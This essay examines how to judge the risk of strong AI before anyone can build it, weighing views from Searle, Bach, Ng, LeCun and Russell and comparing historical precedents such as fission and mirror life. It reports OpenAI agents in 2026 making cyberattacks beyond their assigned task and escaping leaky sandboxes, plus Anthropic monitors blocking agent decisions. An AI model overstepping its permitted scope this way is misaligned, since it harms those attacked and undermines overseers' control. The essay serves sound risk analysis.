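# Judging the risk of strong AI before anyone knows how to build it

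## What does "strong AI" mean, and in what sense does nobody know how to build it?

In this debate, strong AI means a machine that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all intellectual tasks. Researchers and companies more often call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. People have expected such a machine since the first computers of the 1940s, and fears about it range from mass unemployment to human extinction. For most of that time, these fears concerned a machine that no engineer could describe.

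In 2017, the AI researcher Joscha Bach gave a public talk in Melbourne called "Strong AI: Why we should be concerned about something nobody knows how to build", alongside AGI-17, a research conference on general intelligence. According to the talk's synopsis, nobody at the time fully knew how to create a system that rivals human capabilities, and the people who worried about one were mostly futurists outside day-to-day AI research, so many others took strong AI for a science fiction trope. Bach replied that brains already do what strong AI would do, and saw no obvious reason why engineers couldn't reproduce their principles in the near future. Bach thought the narrow AI systems of 2017 were unlikely to scale neatly into general problem-solvers, but that many of the important open questions seemed to be known and solvable.

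The existence of brains is good evidence that a physical system can be intelligent, but it doesn't show how long engineers will need to match a brain. The prediction that strong AI will come "in the near future" therefore needs other evidence. People who agreed that strong AI was possible still disagreed about whether to welcome it. In the evening's set of abstracts, *Synopsis*, by Cheeseman, Bach and colleagues, the AI researcher Peter Cheeseman called the implications for human existence dire, while another speaker, Ben Goertzel, ended the title of his talk with "Thank Goodness".

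### A claim about minds and a claim about ability

The philosopher John Searle had used the phrase "strong AI" differently decades earlier. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used it for the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and has other mental states. He used "weak AI" for the modest view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind.

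Searle attacked the claim about minds with a thought experiment called the Chinese room. He imagines himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to others, which he recognises only by their shapes. People outside call one batch a story, another batch questions, and the symbols he hands back answers. If the rules are good enough, his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of the story. Searle reasoned that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. Some critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle responded that the man could memorise the rulebook and do every step in his head, so that the entire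 system was inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese.

Philosophers have disputed this ever since, but the dispute matters less to the danger of AI than the shared term suggests. Searle assumes that the room answers as well as a native speaker, and denies only that it has a mind. Strong AI in his sense could therefore be impossible even if strong AI in the sense of ability existed and ran much of the economy. *Philosophical Foundations*, a chapter of the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, defines the weak AI hypothesis as the assertion that machines could act as if they were intelligent, so Bach's "strong AI" is an ambitious form of the weak hypothesis. According to the chapter, most AI researchers take the weak hypothesis for granted and do not care about the strong one.

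### Would a machine without a mind be harmless?

Searle himself thought that the question of minds did bear on the danger. In October 2014 he reviewed *Superintelligence*, a book the philosopher Nick Bostrom had published that year, in The New York Review of Books. The book is about machines that far exceed the best humans in nearly all intellectual tasks and might destroy humanity. Searle argued that if the worry is that a malicious superintelligence will destroy us, the malice has to be real. In his view, real motivation requires consciousness, and computers have none because all they do is run programs. He concluded that the prospect of computers rising up on their own "is not a real danger". He allowed that mindless machines could fly aeroplanes and win at chess, and that a human being could program robots to kill everyone in sight, but not that a machine could set out to do so from its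 own desires.

Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that Searle had this backwards, because the danger of AI lies in its behaviour, whether or not it is conscious. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the safety of strong AI, gave the fullest version of this reply in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). Searle had written that the chess computer Deep Blue did not literally play chess against Garry Kasparov, because it was not conscious of anything. Even if he was right, someone whose life depended on the game would care much more about how good the machine's moves were than about whether it was conscious. Bostrom had left open in the book whether a superintelligence would be conscious.

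Software can cause serious harm without having motives. In 2012, faulty trading software at Knight Capital made millions of automated trades in forty-five minutes and lost the firm $440 million, which nobody intended. Russell made the general point in a comment reprinted by the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford. He wrote that the primary concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions" in pursuit of an objective that people have specified badly.

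Searle's position keeps some force only if a machine without a mind must also lack some abilities. MIRI conceded that nobody could rule this out, because nobody understands consciousness well enough to know what it is for. Mark Bishop, a cognitive scientist who accepts the Chinese room argument, held in *The Singularity, or How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI* that computers lack consciousness, understanding and mathematical insight, and that a human working with an AI would therefore always outdo the AI alone. He still feared autonomous weapons, precisely because they would be stupid. To show how stupidity can compound, he described two pricing programs on Amazon that raised their prices in response to each other until a scholarly book about flies cost $23,698,655.93. AI systems have since proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades, which counts against his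 claim about mathematical insight. Overall, the evidence suggests that Searle may be wrong about the danger even if he is right about minds.

### Three kinds of ignorance

"Nobody knows how to build it" can mean that no design exists, that people have a method that works but do not understand the system it produces, or that they can build a capable machine but cannot reliably make it safe. Each of these can be true without the others.

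In 2017 nobody had a design for strong AI. Grace (2016) reported in *Joscha Bach on remaining steps to human-level AI* that Bach thought researchers first had to understand mental representations and the overall architecture of a mind, meaning its components, how they connect and how it learns. He estimated that between 12 and 200 regularities were still to be understood. By a regularity he meant something like backpropagation, the method that works out how each connection in a neural network should change to reduce the network's errors. The top of his range is more than sixteen times the bottom, which suggests how little anyone knew about the work that remained.

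People sometimes know how to make something without understanding how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone could explain its effects. This was already true of neural networks in 2017, though they did only narrow jobs. Bishop cites an experiment in which researchers made an image classifier fail by changing a picture too slightly for the human eye to notice, and the same change fooled a second network that had learned from different pictures. Nobody had designed or expected that weakness. In December 2026 the most capable AI systems are also poorly understood. Most of these are large language models, neural networks that companies train on vast amounts of text. The network predicts the next word of a passage, an automatic procedure adjusts its internal numbers to improve the prediction, and this repeats an enormous number of times, followed by further training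 on tasks. Engineers write the procedure, but nobody writes, or can fully read, what the numbers come to encode. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, lists how well developers can look inside a model among the things that decide whether people lose control of it.

Aspirin also shows that not knowing how something works is not in itself a danger, since doctors could observe what the drug did to patients. Developers have had less reassurance with AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own and may act differently when a task is harder. In 2017, the worry that engineers might build capable machines and fail to make them safe was a forecast about machines that did not exist, but by 2026 there had been incidents. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes one from that summer, in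 which OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task, in an episode involving the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it oversteps its permitted scope. On the launch page *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI reports that an earlier model, running without the safeguards of the public product, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases, and that the newer Astra did so in none.

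That is real progress on a known fault, but it is weaker evidence about faults nobody has seen yet, because OpenAI wrote the test after the incident it imitates. Anthropic's figures are similarly mixed. Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) reports that automatic monitors reviewed more than a billion decisions by the company's internal agents and blocked about one in 47,000, which is a tiny share but still more than 21,000 decisions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei concludes that companies should slow the growth of capabilities so that risk prevention can keep up, which he would be unlikely to recommend if he had a reliable method.

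### Is strong AI still unbuilt?

Whether there is still no design for strong AI in December 2026 depends on the definition. By a loose one, someone built it years ago. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, separates how general a system is from how good it is. He considers the first large language models general, though barely articulate, because people could ask them anything, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. "We got AGI when we started to have language," he told George Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, has used a standard that is looser in another way. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he counted AGI as achieved if an AI agent could create an app that was briefly worth a billion dollars, but he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at zero.

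In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus define AGI strictly, as robust, flexible competence across a wide range of environments, including ones new to the system. They argue that high scores on fixed tests do not establish such competence, and they saw no evidence that any system had met the original standard.

They wrote in February, and some of the evidence they asked for has since arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) sets out the results of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that September. One of the tests, ARC-AGI-3, puts a system in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so it has to work out the goal. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard set-up and 99.9% in one that preserved its reasoning from one step to the next, and on 96% of levels it needed fewer actions than the median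 human. The organisation that runs the test warns that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but only 41.4% on AutomationBench and 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam. OpenAI also announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the company, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra formalised and checked it. As the AGI Society notes, there is no generally accepted test for AGI, so no set of scores can settle whether a system has reached it.

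Bach still says that strong AI does not exist yet. He told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a human being, would have read far less, and would learn and reason much better. The AI researcher Yann LeCun likewise thinks a new architecture is needed. But Bach's standard is about how a machine acquires its abilities, and a machine that learned inefficiently could do just as much good or harm.

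Strong AI here means ability across nearly all intellectual tasks, a definition that falls between the loose and the strict ones. Work inside AI companies is a useful check on whether AI meets it, because research is hard to reduce to a fixed test. Anthropic estimates, according to Infobae, that its model Claude has led 26% of the company's AI research and development since August 2026 and has had some part in more than 90%. In an outside review described in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), the nonprofit METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, but that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. On this evidence, strong AI has not clearly arrived. It is much closer than it was in 2017, but nobody can say whether current methods will achieve it. Developers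 now most visibly lack an understanding of their products and a dependable way to make them safe.

### Some vocabulary for judging chances

Deciding how much to worry about strong AI means judging chances. In ordinary speech, and in most writing on AI, a risk is the chance of something bad. Decision theorists often use the word more narrowly, for cases where people know the possible outcomes and roughly how likely each one is. For example, a car insurer can't tell which drivers will crash next year, but it can predict quite closely from its records how many will.

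Deep uncertainty means that people cannot agree on the probabilities, or cannot even list all the possible outcomes. An eighteen-year-old choosing a training course for a forty-year working life faces deep uncertainty, since some of the jobs of the 2060s do not have names yet. Judging the risk of strong AI is much more like choosing that course than like insuring a car.

People can still express how strongly they believe something as a number from 0 to 1, called a subjective probability. You might give 0.8 to the proposition that your sister will be late for dinner without running an experiment, and your brother might say 0.5 without making a mistake in arithmetic. Experts whose predictions for the arrival of strong AI are decades apart differ in this way. The numbers are not arbitrary, however, because over many dinners you will find out which of you judges better.

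One way to arrive at such a number is to find a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to predict a new one. If a builder promises a new kitchen in six weeks, but your neighbours' last ten kitchens took eleven on average, you plan for eleven. Choosing the class is difficult, and so is not reading too much into it. MIRI gives the example of someone in 1850 who knew the long record of failed flying machines. That person had reason to doubt that one would fly within sixty years, but not to be confident that flight was centuries away.

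Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. If a house worth £300,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is 0.001 × £300,000, or £300 a year. It is worth paying something to guard against a fire, even though one will probably never happen.

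## Is it too early to worry before there is a design?

When the argument about the dangers of strong AI began, nobody knew as much about it as a homeowner buying fire insurance knows about houses and how they burn. Several prominent thinkers concluded that it was too early to worry. Their reasons were quite different, so a reply to one may not answer another.

The broadest argument against worrying is that strong AI will not be built. In *Should we be afraid of AI?* (2016), the philosopher Luciano Floridi called true AI "utterly implausible". He compared the future of AI to a dark room in an unknown building, where you can panic about monsters or turn on the light and avoid the furniture. The furniture stood for problems like Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that picked up so much abuse from Twitter users in 2016 that the company withdrew it after 16 hours.

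In 2019 Stuart Russell, the co-author of the standard AI textbook, answered a similar claim from a report by AI researchers, which had said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, he asked what evidence could show that no arrangement of atoms outperforms a human brain, and added that people can't insure against a catastrophe by betting against human ingenuity. Floridi could fairly reply that he wrote "implausible", not "impossible". His claim is then a judgement of probability, and its most natural support in 2016 was that nobody knew how to build the machine. This is weak evidence when many capable people are trying to find out, and the progress from Tay to systems that prove theorems has weakened it further. Floridi's comparison to a dark room with a light switch by the door also assumes that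 people can see what a technology holds before they commit to it, which is part of the dispute.

### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, who helped start the research group Google Brain, gave the best-known version of the objection in an interview in February 2015. He said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. According to Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he thought the problem might become pressing in hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, but saw no productive way to work on it yet. His technical reason was that human-level AI seemed to him to need very different algorithms, since translation programs trained on far more text than any person could read in a lifetime still translated worse than people.

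Ng was making two claims, that the danger is far off and that nobody can do anything useful about it now. Russell's best-known reply addresses the first. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, we wouldn't wait until 2068 to start on a defence, because we couldn't say in advance how long it would take. When to start depends on how long the preparations will take as well as on when the danger will arrive.

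The asteroid analogy makes Russell's case look easier than it is. Astronomers could calculate the date of the impact, and engineers would know what they had to deflect, so they could start useful work at once. The analogy therefore doesn't refute Ng's second claim, that there is no fruitful problem to work on. In a 2015 forum thread, *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI"), one commenter took this to be his main point. Another observed that people who are unsure of the date can't be confident that they have enough time. That applies to Ng, who had mentioned hundreds or thousands of years but said he didn't know.

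Overpopulation on Mars would also be unusually easy to notice and correct. Settlers could track their population as it grew over generations, and stop immigration or have fewer children when the colony became crowded. The comparison therefore assumes that strong AI will also give long warning and leave time for a remedy.

Russell also objected that the comparison makes strong AI sound like a project nobody has begun, when companies were already putting huge resources into more capable systems. He thought a better analogy was planning to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there. This comes closer to answering Ng's second claim, because settlers need air whichever rocket takes them, so engineers can work on the air supply before anyone has chosen one. The analogy helps only if safe AI also has some requirement that doesn't depend on the design.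 Russell's candidate comes from his worry that people can never completely specify an AI's objectives. His argument is serious, but much less certain than the need for oxygen.

### A turbojet in 1930

Yann LeCun's objection rests on the lack of a design, not on how far off strong AI is. LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for his work on neural networks. In June 2023, TechSpot reported that he had compared questions about the safety of human-level AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody had invented the turbojet yet, and it later became extremely reliable. In *Yann LeCun*, an interview TIME published that year, he said that anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a jet engine to blow up, but building one that doesn't takes real expertise. He considered AI safety an engineering problem that researchers had not begun to solve,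 because they had no good design for a superintelligence.

He is right that much safety work needs a particular machine, since an engineer can't check a turbine blade for cracks before anyone has designed it. But aviation became safer by learning from its failures, and that may not be possible with superintelligence. TIME's editors added a note to the interview saying that the trial and error behind today's safe airliners killed thousands of passengers. After each crash, investigators could study the wreck and engineers could improve the next model. If the first serious failure of a superintelligence were an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers, nobody would be able to investigate it and build a safer system.

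LeCun rejects that picture. He compared it to building the first transatlantic jet and flying a thousand people on it without a test, which nobody would do. He expects AI to progress in steps, perhaps to a machine as capable as a rat's brain, running in a data centre with an off switch. On this view, early failures will be small and engineers will learn from them.

The cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in the summer of 2026, and the fix that followed, fit this view. It is still unclear whether failures in weaker systems resemble those in stronger ones closely enough for people to learn the right lessons from them. Some people who expected gradual progress have lost confidence that it will be enough. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher, long believed that AI would advance fairly gradually and that people would make it safe, but Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human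 extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

### Would anyone deploy an unsafe machine?

LeCun's confidence also rests on the claim, which he made in 2023, that "if you realize it's not safe you just don't build it." Heads of large companies made similar claims in September 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said that companies could move quickly and pause when a system was not safe. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said that competition and liability already gave developers enough reason to be careful.

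This argument has some merit, because a company that sells a dangerous product can lose customers and be sued. Whole countries can also hold back, as Russell's own example of nuclear power shows. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much nuclear capacity each year as it had just before the Chernobyl disaster of 1986. But countries held back after the accident. Liability also becomes a weaker deterrent as the harm grows, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and nobody could sue after human extinction.

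The claim holds in advance only if builders notice the danger in time and all of them then stop, including those who suspect that their rivals won't. A decision about deployment also doesn't protect anyone from a system that does harm during development. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), LeCun said that OpenAI's agents were supposed to be in sandboxes, sealed environments that keep a program away from other computers, but that these were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents totally preventable, which may well be true, but one of the best-funded AI companies in the world did not prevent them.

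Russell made a related point in reply to the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had argued that advanced societies have a culture of safety that will take care of AI. A working safety culture consists of people who point out how things could fail and find ways to prevent it, so trusting engineers to catch the danger is a poor reason to discourage people from looking for it.

### How much does a late start cost?

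A simple calculation illustrates Russell's point about preparation time. Suppose that strong AI has a 2% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, and that making it safe takes 20 years of work. The chance that it does not arrive within 20 years is 0.98²⁰, or about 67%. If people start now, there is therefore about a 33% chance that it arrives before they finish. If they wait ten years, they finish in year 30, and that chance rises to 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%.

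The 2% figure is an illustration and not an extreme one, since it gives strong AI an even chance of arriving within about 34 years. A chance of 0.2% a year, or an average wait of 500 years, is closer to Ng's view in 2015. At that rate, people who start now have a 4% chance of being too late, and those who wait ten years have a 6% chance. Being too late would not necessarily lead to catastrophe, because a machine that arrives early might be harmless or people might hold it back.

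Ng's better point, that early work may be worth little, changes the result much more. The sum above counts a year of work done without a design the same as a year done later. The table keeps the 2% chance and assumes work starts now, but counts the first ten years for less.

| Value of each of the first ten years, compared with a later year | Work finished in | Chance that strong AI comes first |
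|---|---|---|
| The same | year 20 | 33% |
| Half | year 25 | 40% |
| A tenth | year 29 | 44% |
| Nothing | year 30 | 45% |

If early work is worth half as much as later work, starting immediately lowers the chance of being too late by about six percentage points. If it is worth a tenth as much, the gain is only about one point, and a sensible person might spend the money on something else. One point could still matter a lot if finishing late often led to catastrophe, but the case for starting immediately is far weaker than the asteroid analogy makes it seem.

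Yet if the objection is right and safety work is worthless until there is a design, there is less reason to do that work early but more reason to worry. The 20 years of safety work would then begin only when the design appears. The engineer Frank Whittle applied for a patent on a turbojet in January 1930, and his first engine ran in 1937. If strong AI also took seven years to go from design to working machine, safety would come 13 years late, whether the design appeared in 2030 or in 2130. To avoid that risk, every developer would have to leave a working machine unused for 13 years.

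An objector can reply that 20 years is a guess, and that engineers with a real design might need only two. That would remove the problem, since two years fit easily into seven. But LeCun's own analogy supports a longer estimate. He told TIME that airliners took decades of fine-tuning to become as safe as they are, and all of that came after the design.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in his book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but they can't foresee its effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission on the motor car in the early twentieth century, which considered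 the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads the most serious problem. The commissioners dealt sensibly with the problem they could see, but nobody could have told them with any confidence what cars would do to cities.

The first half of the dilemma supports Ng and LeCun, since people who worked on the safety of strong AI in 2015 may have been worrying about a problem that would never arise. The second half supports Russell, and LeCun's own complaints about the industry illustrate it. He holds that large language models are the wrong basis for intelligent machines and that developers can make them safe only by fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model's behaviour. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he said at a conference in June 2026 that Silicon Valley had become a "monoculture" built on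 these models. If he is right, the industry waited until it had a design and then committed itself to one that is hard to make safe.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem, and advised people to prefer technologies that they can still correct after finding a mistake. LeCun and his opponents differ in practice over this kind of reversibility. LeCun defends open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei told a US Senate hearing in 2023 that a developer who releases a powerful model this way can no longer control its use. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) reports that warning along with LeCun's charge on 22 November that Amodei exaggerates the dangers so that open models become illegal and he stays in control. Amodei had said in July that Anthropic never advocated a ban on open models. Open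 release benefits research and competition, but nobody can recall a downloaded model, so by Collingridge's test it requires more confidence beforehand.

An off switch would be the simplest form of correction. Whether it would work on a superintelligence depends partly on whether instrumental convergence is true. This is the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as staying switched on.

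### What Ng and LeCun say now

Ng still dismisses the risk of human extinction from AI. In July 2025 he called AGI overhyped and said that for a long time there would be many things that humans could do and AI could not, according to The Hans India's *Andrew Ng*. Constantin (2026), in *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*, reports that Ng told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the chance of AI causing human extinction was roughly one in 10 million over a century. With eight billion people alive today, that is an expected loss of about 800 lives, so anyone who trusts the figure has little reason to worry.

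Ng no longer says that it is too early to work on controlling AI. In October 2026 he told a conference in New Delhi that engineers had learned to control aeroplanes well by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. "We are now in the middle of that process with AI," he said, according to NDTV Profit's *'A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make'* (2026). He described the attacks by OpenAI's agents as engineering problems and gave the company credit for taking them seriously. This is a change from his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, a problem nobody is working to solve. Less than twelve years after that interview, his disagreement with Russell is mainly about whether ordinary engineering will be enough.

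Ng and LeCun also accuse AI companies of spreading fear for profit. Ng says that fear brings publicity, impresses investors and encourages rules that would shut out free competitors. Companies do have such motives, but their warnings could still be true, and LeCun has a rival technology to sell. In a 2026 letter to his readers, *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Ng wrote that he respects people who sincerely fear extinction, even though he deeply disagrees with them.

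LeCun told Forlini in October 2026 that he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thinks human-level AI is possible and is trying to build it. He left Meta in late 2025 to found AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion and which he hopes will lead "perhaps all the way to human intelligence", though not next year. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) observes that his dispute with Amodei therefore begins with the technology that is supposed to create the danger. In Seoul he pointed out that no robot can do what a ten-year-old can, and no car can yet drive itself everywhere, although a teenager learns to drive in a few hours. The Korea Times' *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026) reports that he sees a huge gap between systems that handle language and those that understand the real world.

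His proposed architecture is meant to close that gap. It centres on a world model, a component that predicts events instead of words, including the results of the system's own actions. LeCun's joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, turns a scene into an abstract summary and predicts the summary of what follows, so it doesn't have to predict every visual detail. Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* describes a test of one such system, V-JEPA 2. Researchers at Meta trained it on more than a million hours of video and then on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then plan how robot arms in two laboratories should pick up and place objects, without any training data from those laboratories. That is impressive for so little robot data, but still far short of what a ten-year-old can do.

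LeCun also expects this architecture to be safe by design. The system would choose its actions by predicting their results, and engineers would hard-wire certain objectives so that it could not choose an action that violated them. He compares writing these guardrails to writing laws for people. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because people find loopholes in laws and legislators close them afterwards. A guardrail against injuring people also works only as well as the system predicts who will get hurt. Still, LeCun proposed these guardrails before he had a good design for a superintelligence, so he evidently sees some value in early safety work.

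Yann LeCun's present confidence rests mostly on his expectation that AI will develop slowly enough to give warning. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he told an event in Seoul that developing AI is safer than building a jet, given proper safety standards, and that no all-powerful system can suddenly appear because AI evolves gradually in many fields. He also said that current AI mostly reproduces existing knowledge, except in mathematics and software. But AI research consists largely of mathematics and software, so systems that are good at both could shorten the search for a new architecture, including his own, and reduce the warning time.

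## What happened when people judged other dangers before the thing was built?

Historians and scientists have recorded, in some detail, six cases in which people had to judge a danger before anyone had built the thing they feared. Their basis for judging ranged from careful calculations to little more than an idea. Ng and LeCun both draw reassurance from aviation, but engineers there learned from machines that already flew, so these six cases are closer precedents for strong AI.

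### A mechanism without a design

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that hopes of getting power from the transformation of atoms were "the merest moonshine". He had good evidence about the method he knew. His laboratory fired protons at atoms, but most of the protons missed, and the process used far more energy than it released.

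The physicist Leo Szilard read about the speech in a London newspaper and thought of another method. The American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary* dates his idea to 12 September, the day after the speech. If a neutron could break up an atom and release two neutrons, each of these could break up another atom, and the reaction would multiply. Szilard had a mechanism but no design, because he knew of no element that behaved this way. He suspected beryllium, but only because physicists had published a wrong value for the mass of helium. The patent he applied for in 1934 relied partly on particles that nobody had observed, and the device in it would not have worked. He still assigned it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret, because he had read a novel by H. G. Wells about a war fought with atomic bombs.

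Other physicists had reasonable grounds for ignoring Szilard until the end of 1938, when chemists in Berlin found that neutrons split uranium. Szilard then took his idea to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Enrico Fermi about it. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a companion page to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Fermi's first answer was "Nuts!" He explained that he meant a remote possibility, perhaps 10%. Rabi objected that 10% is not remote if people may die of it. Fermi's team achieved the first chain reaction on 2 December 1942, and atomic bombs destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki less than twelve years after Rutherford's speech.

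Rutherford had extended a sound judgement about one method to every possible method. Szilard was wrong about the element and some of the particles, but right about the kind of reaction. His early work let him see at once why fission mattered. His example is weak evidence against Ng's claim that nobody can work productively on such a distant problem, because people remember Szilard and forget the inventors whose patents never became workable.

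In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described another mechanism that nobody could build, the assembler. It would be a machine the size of a large molecule that made things atom by atom, including copies of itself. If each copy took 1,000 seconds, one assembler would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. With enough raw material, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days. Drexler feared that assemblers able to use ordinary matter as raw material might escape and turn the living world into a mass of copies, known as "grey goo". He didn't estimate how likely this was.

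Nobody has built an assembler, and the chemist Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate, argued that nobody could, because its "fingers" would be too fat and too sticky to place single atoms. Drexler never accepted this, but he revised his view of the danger for a different reason. In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Chris Phoenix and Drexler argued that manufacturing atom by atom doesn't need machines that roam freely, and that a small factory with fixed machinery would work better and could not run wild. Making grey goo would therefore take deliberate, difficult work, they argued, though they still worried that people would use the technology to make weapons.

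Drexler's arithmetic was correct, but he assumed that engineers might want machines that could survive and multiply in the wild. A sceptic can fairly ask whether fears about strong AI also depend on a feature its builders would leave out, such as goals it pursues on its own. The best reply is that companies already build AI agents that pursue tasks on their own, because customers want them.

### Biologists who stopped their own work

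In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and have bacteria copy it. One planned experiment would have put DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and nobody knew whether the altered bacteria could escape and spread cancer. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking laboratories everywhere to put off the riskiest experiments, and the laboratories did.

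About 140 researchers met the following February at Asilomar, in California. They ranked experiments by suspected danger, without trying to calculate a probability, and matched the precautions to the rank, from ordinary laboratory care to sealed rooms and bacteria too weak to survive outside the lab. They postponed a few experiments. The US National Institutes of Health turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976, and relaxed them within a few years as tests on mice and experience suggested that the danger was small. *Nuclear Before Trinity* (2026), an essay on mirror life, describes the result as decades of research without incident. James Watson, who had signed Berg's letter, came to think the alarm baseless. He may well have been right about the danger, but nobody knew that in 1974, and the pause lasted less than a year.

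Biologists face a harder version of the same choice with mirror bacteria. Many of the molecules of life could exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands. Known organisms build their proteins almost entirely from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise bacteria by the shape of their molecules, as do many of the viruses and predators that keep bacteria in check. A mirror bacterium might therefore spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

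In December 2024, 38 researchers warned in *Science* against creating mirror bacteria and published a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that several of them had earlier regarded mirror organisms as a long-term scientific goal. The group thought scientists were at least a decade from being able to make a mirror bacterium, and did not estimate the probability of catastrophe. Some of the biology is reassuring, since a mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use. British scientific advisers have pointed out that its reversed molecules, which might hide it from the immune system, could also make it worse at infecting ordinary cells, according to KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*.

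Scientists and funders responded to the risk of mirror life faster than governments did. ECOticias reports that nearly 100 experts signed an appeal in February 2025 against creating mirror life unless research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. Hindustan Times' *‘Mirror life’* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium and that the Sloan Foundation, a research funder, ruled out support for mirror organisms. The main British funding agency only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people could misuse. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* quotes a biosecurity expert who was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not imposed an immediate moratorium.

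Laboratories have made mirror versions of several cell components, including enzymes, and in March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing. That July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to renounce mirror life even if it suspected others of pursuing it, and to start early on laws and treaties because they take so long. Most experts think the danger is one to three decades away, according to GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026).

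*Nuclear Before Trinity* observes that mirror organisms offer only marginal benefits, whereas the benefits of recombinant DNA were transformative. Strong AI is more like recombinant DNA in this respect, so people who want to halt it are asking for a much larger sacrifice than biologists were in 2024, when they called for giving up mirror organisms.

### When scientists could calculate

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air until its nitrogen nuclei fused, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the planet. Hans Bethe, who soon headed the theory division at the Los Alamos laboratory, found faulty assumptions in Teller's calculation. "I didn't believe it from the first minute," he said in an interview forty years later, quoted in Nautilus. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024)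 explains that the physicists could not rule out ignition because nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

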